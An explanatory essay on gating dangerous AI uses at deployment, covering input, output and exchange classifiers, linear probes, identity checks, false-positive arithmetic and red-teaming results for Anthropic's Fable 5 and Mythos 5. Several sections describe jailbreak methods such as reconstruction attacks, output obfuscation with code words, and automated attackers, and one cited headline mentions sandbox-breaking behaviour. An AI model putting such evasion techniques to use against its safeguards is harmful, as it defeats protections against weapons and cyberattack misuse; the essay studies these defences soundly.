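# Gating dangerous AI uses at deployment rather than controlling training

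## What it means to control uses instead of training

Deployment gating means controlling who may use which abilities of a finished AI model, and for what, without restricting how anyone trains it. The company that runs the model screens requests and answers, checks who its customers are, and reserves some abilities for people it has vetted. Developers do most of this voluntarily, but a government could require it by law as an alternative to licensing or supervising the training of powerful models. Deployment gating mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time, because they are the most likely to give real help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid.

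### From the training run to the user's request

A model starts as data. Developers gather text, images and code, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. A rule could already apply here: PauseAI, in *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, suggests banning training data that teaches hacking or the making of biological weapons. (PauseAI is a campaign group that favours rules as early in the process as possible.)

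In the next stage, pre-training, the developer runs the data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Regulators can track hardware on that scale, so most training rules apply at this stage. A state can license runs above a certain size, demand reports on them, or restrict the sale of the chips.

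In post-training, the developer refines the raw model, for instance by teaching it to follow some instructions and refuse others. Much of this is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change the model's behaviour. Another technique is distillation, training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Both can cost far less than pre-training, and outsiders can sometimes fine-tune or distil somebody else's finished model, so a rule written for huge training runs may not cover either technique.

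Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, so rules at this stage concern theft and transfer. For example, the Biden administration issued rules in early 2025 that barred the export of unpublished weights to US adversaries (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

The developer can then keep the model for its own use (internal deployment), host it as a service, or publish the weights for download, which makes it an open-weight model. A rule could forbid publication or set conditions for the service. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Hosting matters a good deal for gating because the filters are part of the system, so somebody who downloads only the weights gets a model without them.

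The last point of control is the request. On a hosted service, every request passes through servers controlled by the developer or by a company building on the developer's model. The operator can log the request, block it or close the account. A rule at this point can set what the service may answer and to whom, and ordinary criminal law still covers what the user does with the answer.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, traces AI through seven groups of actors, from chip makers to end users, and offers the rule of thumb that rules are blunter the further upstream they apply. A limit on chips restricts vaccine research as much as weapons research. A rule further downstream can target a single use, but then somebody has to monitor uses, which is hard at scale and may be left to firms with little money or motive to do it. *Technical Requirements for Halting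 Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates restrictions on training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, restrictions on training are less relevant and governance has to focus on inference.

### Two kinds of legal authority

A use-based mandate is legal authority over who may use which AI capabilities and for what purposes, but not over who may train a model. Training jurisdiction is legal authority over model training, for example through licences or through duties that depend on the computing power used.

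Curl and Rozenshtein give examples from two American states that address much the same concern, one by restricting use and the other by restricting training. Illinois has banned AI therapy chatbots. Developers there may still train a model capable of acting as a therapist, but nobody may offer it as one. A bill in Tennessee would instead make it a felony to train a language model to "provide emotional support", so a developer could commit the offence before anyone used the model.

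A use-based mandate can also govern all access to a chatbot without regulating how the model is trained. The GUARD Act, a US bill meant mainly to protect children, would make chatbot providers verify the identity of every user, including adults. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*, users might have to provide a government ID, a face scan or financial records.

Many proposals do not fit neatly into either category. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill that US Representative Lori Trahan's office published in July, defines catastrophic risk in terms of a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so it covers both development and use. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) promotes regulating use rather than development, but this need not involve gating. The first item in a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* is to punish harmful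 uses of AI, which a state can do afterwards without anyone having screened the request.

### The gating tools

A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests, answers or both, and decides whether an exchange falls in a restricted category, such as work on dangerous pathogens. If it does, the service can refuse or use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier blocks or reroutes. Developers deliberately accept some false positives by blocking a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Classifiers also miss harmful requests, often because of a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak is narrow if it unlocks one specific behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

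In an identity check, known by the banking term "know your customer" (KYC), the provider verifies who a customer is, and often what they do, before giving them access. If a virologist at a known institute and an anonymous user send the same question, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, but an identity check might. The check also gives the provider a record of the customer's name, which can help it keep out banned users and help prosecutors identify whom to charge.

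Structured access means offering a model through a service that its developer controls, instead of handing over the model itself. The other tools depend on it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a developer who hosts a model can update its filters, withdraw access or shut it down, but can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Structured access also lets a developer give different users different levels of access. The general public might get a heavily filtered version, while vetted users in a trusted access programme get the same model with some safeguards relaxed. A developer can also withhold a model from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026 because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

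These are only some of the safeguards that developers use. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI and the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), describes current practice as five safeguards on three levels. Post-training techniques and the filtering of data before pre-training change the model itself. Monitoring and access control apply at deployment. Monitoring includes classifiers, while access control includes identity checks and structured access. Testing the model before deployment belongs to the governance level, because the results inform whether to release the model, on what conditions and with which safeguards. Gating therefore corresponds to the deployment level, though it depends on the tests to show which abilities need a gate.

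The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gives two reasons for not relying on removing dangerous knowledge from a model as an alternative to gating its use. Much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, so removing everything risky would make the model much worse at medicine and computer defence. The removal may also not last, since a user can put missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the model or pasting the material into a request. Developers can delete specific knowledge after training, but fine-tuning on a small set of examples may undo this. For now, the Forum's members rely more on measures that apply after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

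### What gating is meant to stop, and whom

The misuse in question is limited to a few extreme cases, namely biological and chemical weapons (policy documents usually add radiological and nuclear ones) and serious cyberattacks. Under the Frontier Act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. For weapons, the relevant question under the bill is whether the model provided "assistance that is not publicly available". Researchers use a similar concept, uplift, for the help a model gives someone towards a harmful goal beyond what they could get elsewhere, so a model that recites a textbook provides little or no uplift.

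The evidence behind the two worries differs. On biology, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices building weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than demonstrating it, so gating in biology is largely a precaution. On cyberattacks, the companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. Dual use is also most awkward in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step both to exploiting it and to repairing it, as the Frontier Model Forum notes in its work on cyber risk. A filter that blocks an attacker's question will therefore often block a defender's too.

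How much gating helps depends on who is trying to get past it. Zhang complains that safety tests often don't describe the attacker, and proposes six attributes for doing so: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

A novice is short of nearly all of these, especially knowledge, which a model supplies most easily. A blocked request may well end the attempt. A skilled criminal, such as someone who already writes malware, wants the model more for speed than for instruction and knows better how to get around a filter. A well-funded group also has more people, equipment and patience. It could split a project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, or rent hardware to run an open-weight model that has no gate. A state can do all of this and may also be able to steal weights or train its own model, so gating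 someone else's service will probably slow it down at most.

Frontier models may already be able to help actors in the middle of this range. Zhang reports that in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A test that used only novices would have provided little evidence about that risk.

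Legal reach varies along the same scale. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the court's jurisdiction, so it can reach a domestic criminal but not a foreign intelligence service. For adversaries the courts can't reach, they see more value in controlling chips and rented computing power, which again means controlling training.

### The short history of compute thresholds

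The early government measures aimed specifically at frontier models applied mostly to training, and in particular to the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and a second one for data centres able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A data centre performing 10^20 operations a second would reach the first threshold in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

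Caputo explains why computing power seemed like such a good basis for regulation. Researchers had found that a model's performance improved predictably with the computing power and data used in pre-training. The necessary chips and energy were scarce and traceable, and only a few rich companies could buy enough of them. Regulators could therefore use a computing threshold to identify the models most likely to be dangerous before anyone had tested them, while sparing small firms and ordinary users the paperwork.

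California nearly enacted its own law, SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, to the relief of critics such as a16z partner Casado (*Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, 2024). In 2025 the state enacted a milder law, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they manage risk and to report serious safety incidents. The state can sue developers for up to $1 million if they fail to report or break their own published rules.

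President Trump revoked the federal order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the European Union's threshold remains. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The provider must then evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also classify a model based on its capabilities, regardless of how much computation its training used. The Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the survey of the same name.

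The number has become a less reliable guide since lawmakers chose it. Caputo warned in early 2025 that developers were finding gains outside pre-training. A year later, Bengio and colleagues confirmed that improvements increasingly came from post-training and from giving models more computing time for each answer, although larger training runs still helped. Some newer proposals set thresholds in dollars instead. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, a 2026 announcement from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill that would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

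Counting operations or dollars doesn't show what a particular user wants from a model, which is where a use-based mandate would begin. It is an open question whether a public body could police only the dangerous uses or would end up having to control every frontier model. The question became a practical one in June 2026, when a US order took two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline.

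## How classifiers screen requests and answers

Anthropic built Fable 5's safeguards on a method its researchers had published about a year and a half earlier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on thousands of jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical-weapons questions, and the model's own safety training stopped only 14% of them. They added two other language models instead of retraining the main one. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the main model produces it.

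### From written rules to a trained classifier

The researchers start with what they call a constitution, a document in ordinary English that lists kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. (Anthropic uses the same word for its much broader statement of how Claude should behave.) For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up production. The allowed list includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Listing what to allow was essential for keeping false positives down.

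The researchers then have a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that makes a model refuse, write a large number of labelled examples. It writes requests for every category in the constitution, and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers make more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. They also give the helpful-only model descriptions of existing jailbreaks and ask it to invent new ones. Finally, they add harmless exchanges collected from contractors.

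The researchers use these examples to fine-tune a language model into an input classifier, which reads the whole request and decides whether to block it. They also train it to block requests in which the user tries to agree on a code with the main model, because a coded answer might get past the classifier that checks answers.

Screening answers is harder than screening requests because users expect to read an answer while the model is still writing it. Waiting for the complete answer would make the user wait too, so the output classifier estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the service cuts the answer off.

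To train this, the researchers label each complete answer as harmful ($y=1$) or harmless ($y=0$), and penalise the classifier at every position in the answer for the gap between its estimate and the label. For an answer with tokens $t_1$ to $t_T$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

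The penalties in the sum are binary cross-entropy, which grows quickly when an estimate is confident and wrong. The other term trains the classifier on ordinary next-token prediction to stabilise training, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Early in training, the estimate at each position depends only on the score at that position. Over the first three-quarters of the run, the researchers gradually replace that score with the highest score up to that position. This matches how the service works, since a single score above the threshold ends the answer and later tokens can't undo it.

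Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks while holding false positives under fixed limits. Under one limit, the share of multi-turn conversations flagged by the full system in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the share the unguarded model refused. Because the developer largely chooses a classifier's false-positive rate, a low rate is hard to judge without knowing how much harmful material gets through at that setting.

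### What the first generation cost

An early prototype, which Sharma and colleagues tuned mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which was too much for a commercial product. For the improved version, they greatly expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version blocked more than 95% of the test jailbreaks. It increased refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

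The 0.38 figure is slightly less reliable than it looks. It represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it applies to a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers used the improved method with the prototype's constitution, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The increase in false positives was also more noticeable on chemistry questions, so an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with chemistry, understates how often chemists are wrongly refused.

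The same experiments showed that larger classifiers resist jailbreaks better, so a developer who cuts computing costs by using a smaller classifier loses some protection.

### Judging the exchange as a whole

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user spreads a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces, such as functions in a code file, and asks the model to reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier that receives only the answer cannot determine what "food flavorings" stands for.

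The researchers therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer as it is generated, together with the request that prompted it. This needed no new training technique, since the existing input classifier worked well when run on the whole exchange. But a fairly large model now had to read every answer instead of a smaller one, so the safeguards used about 50% more computing power.

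To reduce compute, they split the screening into two stages. A small classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges (about 10% of traffic) to the main classifier. A false alarm by the small classifier only triggers a second look, so the developer can make it very sensitive without annoying users. This version used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from updating the main classifier and making its pipeline more efficient, which by itself reduced compute by a factor of 3.

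The largest saving came from hardly using a separate model at all. While a language model produces a token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$p = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi + b)$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already processed the text, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

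A simple probe's scores fluctuate sharply from token to token, and the researchers made two changes to its training. They average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't end an answer. They also give the most weight in the loss to positions where the probe's estimate of harm is highest. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one open with the same sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate on that sentence, since it appears once under each label. With the new weighting, the probe can score the opening as harmless and raise its estimate only when the harmful part begins.

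In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then judges each escalated exchange by a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. But the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

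The researchers also rebuilt the first-generation design with newer components, so that they could compare all four systems:

| System | Computing cost (rebuilt first generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe (final system) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

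Cunningham and colleagues highlight a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the rebuilt first generation. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as the main model, for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different models, traffic and rules. Against the rebuilt first generation, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade without a probe. So the second generation's clearest gains were in compute use and resistance to attack, with a smaller reduction in false positives. The 0.05% rate is still very low. It comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic,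 which the classifiers scored in the background.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Those refusal rates are for classifiers that screened for a narrow range of weapons-related content. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, covered far more. They screened for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners with some of the safeguards lifted, so the classifiers were the main safeguard preventing the general public from using Mythos-level abilities.

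Flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, and the service told users whenever it switched. Switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That ceiling is a hundred times the earlier system's 0.05%, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A session can contain many requests, and it counts if just one of them triggers a classifier.

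Most of the difference comes from how wide a range of requests the classifiers catch. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer certain this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced groups and partly because models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and accepted that nearly all the people affected would be harmless. It later explained that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

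*Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 also gave degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI, an area missing from Anthropic's list. Anthropic revised these safeguards soon after the launch, according to an 11 June changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

A fallback is much less disruptive to users than a refusal, so a developer can trigger it often. But a blocked attacker still gets help from the fallback model. Anthropic concluded that the later Fable 5.1 performed nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers fired on every cyber test. This kind of gating limits the available help to what the fallback model provides, so its safety depends on how safe that model is.

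Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin protects against some jailbreaks, since a trick that shifts the classifier's boundary a little may unlock only harmless requests.

Each widening of the safety margin produces more false positives. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

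For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the categories that its classifiers are supposed to tell apart:

- **Prohibited use** covers things like ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and malware development. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** covers penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. The classifiers block this too.
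- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic means to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction, as part of the safety margin.
- **Benign use** includes secure coding, debugging, installing patches and analysing existing malware. Any block here is probably a false positive.

By this standard, the classifiers made many mistakes at launch. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards, although secure coding is near the top of Anthropic's list of benign uses. These are individual reports, so they can't establish how often the classifiers made such mistakes.

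### Moving the lines in August and September

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the same procedure that Sharma and colleagues had used. Anthropic rewrote the constitution with much more detail on harmless uses, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or biology homework should now rarely notice the classifier. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

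Anthropic gave no false-negative rate for the new classifier, which is the share of harmful requests it misses. It said only that it had verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. This omission is significant because a classifier can produce 85% fewer fallbacks either because it has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones or because someone has loosened its threshold. Anthropic says the classifier got better, and the retraining makes this plausible, but an outsider would need the false-negative rates from before and after the change to check.

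With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic changed which cybersecurity requests it blocks. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the same two-stage design, in which a probe escalates anything related to cybersecurity and a trained classifier then helps decide whether to block it. Anyone may now ask Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but the classifiers still block the same request for compiled binaries, the form in which vendors usually ship it. Anthropic reasons that defenders typically have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

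Anthropic did publish evidence on misses here, reporting that the classifiers flagged essentially all of the harmful examples in its test of cyber coverage. This is better than having no figure, but Anthropic wrote both the test and the classifiers, and a near-perfect score doesn't show where the safeguards begin to fail. Fable 5.1 blocked much less harmless defensive work than Fable 5 had at launch. It still blocked more than Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

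Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. It also reports 85% fewer interventions on biology and medical questions, but that figure probably refers to the August change, since Fable 5.1 launched with Fable 5's biological safeguards. Anthropic was under commercial pressure to reduce interventions. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) also lists safeguards among the subjects of customer feedback.

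Classifiers can also lower a model's performance on harmless tasks, which refusal and fallback rates don't fully capture. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any difference in their scores must come from what surrounds the model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic's results show Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks are unrelated to cybersecurity. Long technical tasks have many steps, and a single wrongly flagged step can switch the work to a weaker model.

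Anthropic still uses this arrangement. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model, with cybersecurity and biology safeguards in the version for general users.

### How much a flag proves

Even if a classifier has a tiny false-positive rate, almost everything it flags can be harmless, because attackers are so rare. The following example is illustrative, and nobody knows the true number of attackers.

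Suppose a service handles 100 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier catches 95 of the 100, and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, which is about 50,000 sessions. The share of flags that are correct is then

$$\frac{95}{95 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.0019$$

or about 0.2%. Roughly one flagged session in 527 is malicious.

This is a good classifier by most standards. A malicious session is 1,900 times as likely to trigger it as a harmless one (95% against 0.05%). But if one session in a million is malicious, only about 0.2% of flags are correct. That share depends on the assumed number of malicious sessions. With 10,000 instead of 100, about 16% of flags would be correct.

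Whether 0.2% is good enough depends on what the service does with flagged sessions. If it uses a fallback, it gives about 526 harmless users a somewhat worse answer for each malicious session it catches. That seems like a reasonable trade if even a few of the caught sessions might have contributed to a biological weapon. If the service closed the account behind every flagged session, or reported the user to the police, it would penalise tens of thousands of innocent people to catch 95 guilty ones.

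Repeated flags on the same account add limited evidence of malice because the classifier's errors are strongly correlated. A graduate student in virology will trigger the classifier on Tuesday for the same reason as on Monday. If the errors were independent, a second flag would raise the odds to about 3.6 to 1 in favour of malice. A flag can still justify a closer look. Flagging reduces 100 million sessions to about 50,000, few enough to make a more resource-intensive check practical. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives.

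A classifier as broad as the one at Fable 5's launch would flag far more harmless sessions for each malicious one. If it flagged 5% of 100 million sessions, that would be 5 million flags, and even if they included all 100 malicious sessions, only one flag in 50,000 would point to an attacker. Many of the other flags would still be correct about content, because the classifier was meant to flag biology and the users were asking about biology.

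### When the text is the same

Better training data can teach a classifier that a blog post about hacking is not an attack, but it can't help when a researcher and an attacker send the same request. The classifier gives both requests the same score, so any threshold either blocks both people or lets both through.

This happens in ordinary research. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Its models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They had no specific training for the task but outperformed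 specialised protein models. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

A competent attacker will also deliberately make a request look like research. More context in the conversation may help with careless users, but an attacker can type "I work at a vaccine laboratory" as easily as a vaccine researcher can. A developer cannot count on the main model to doubt such statements either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

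For dual-use requests, a developer has to decide whether helping legitimate users matters more than stopping attackers. Anthropic blocks such requests in virology, even from researchers, since one success by an attacker could be catastrophic. It allows requests about vulnerabilities in source code, even though some come from attackers, because it believes defenders gain more. Distinguishing source code from binaries is a clever but rough way to infer something about the user, since anyone, including an attacker, can download the source code of an open-source program.

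Another option is to restrict the form of the answer. Claude Security, an Anthropic product for business customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a codebase and suggest patches, which a human then reviews. Customers benefit from the stronger model but cannot ask it for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that providing only a specific output, such as a patch, carries less risk than direct access. This works when the useful output mostly helps defenders. An equivalent for virologists is harder to think of, because they may need the same protocol that an attacker wants.

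Anthropic accepts that whether penetration testing and other high-risk dual-use work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and what authorisation they have. It expects to keep blocking such requests on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

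## How well the safeguards resist jailbreaks

SC Media reports that Fable 5's classifiers blocked 100% of the offensive cyber tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them. Real attackers, however, do try to evade classifiers, and can keep trying after each failure. Developers measure resistance to such attempts by red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, often for a cash prize.

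### Tests of the first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues ran their first large test on a prototype of their classifiers. They gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would draw detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result applies to a very strict filter, and one that customers would tolerate may do worse.

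In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to jailbreak its safeguards and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000. The 339 people who passed at least one question put in about 3,700 hours, and all 13,960 users together put in more than 10,000.

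Sharma and colleagues point out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while on a live service it could have investigated suspicious users and patched weaknesses. The first difference probably matters much less in cybersecurity, where an attacker can run code to see whether it works.

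### Tests of the second generation

For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues again used eight questions about weapons and had language models grade the answers against a checklist for each question. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many checklist criteria as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

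| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 (27 hours on average) |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 (100 hours) |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Cascade with probe (final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

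The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final system had the same rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt as the rebuilt first generation, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the prize rules partway through the series, so the four rows aren't strictly comparable.

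The results also depend heavily on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This chance falls to 5% when $\lambda n \approx 3$, so $n$ hours without a universal jailbreak rule out rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Testers found none in 1,736 hours on the final system, which rules out a rate higher than about one per 580 hours. A team of ten working full time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half. The calculation assumes that every hour is equally productive, so it overstates the system's resistance if real attackers are more skilled than the testers.

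### Fable 5 and its successors

Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. By the same calculation, universal jailbreaks could still be as frequent as one every 330 hours or so. Other outside red-teamers also failed to find a universal jailbreak for long tasks in which the model takes many steps by itself.

But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial session. Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak at the end of June. Even so, AISI's progress is probably the most informative of the launch results, because it suggests that a skilled team could get much further per hour than the average bounty hunter.

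Anthropic also used an automated attacker, which had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on more realistic ones. In a separate test, an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. This suggests good protection against people who copy known techniques, but it is weak evidence of protection against people who invent their own.

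Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but Pogorelec gives no testing hours or vulnerability counts for outsiders to check this claim against.

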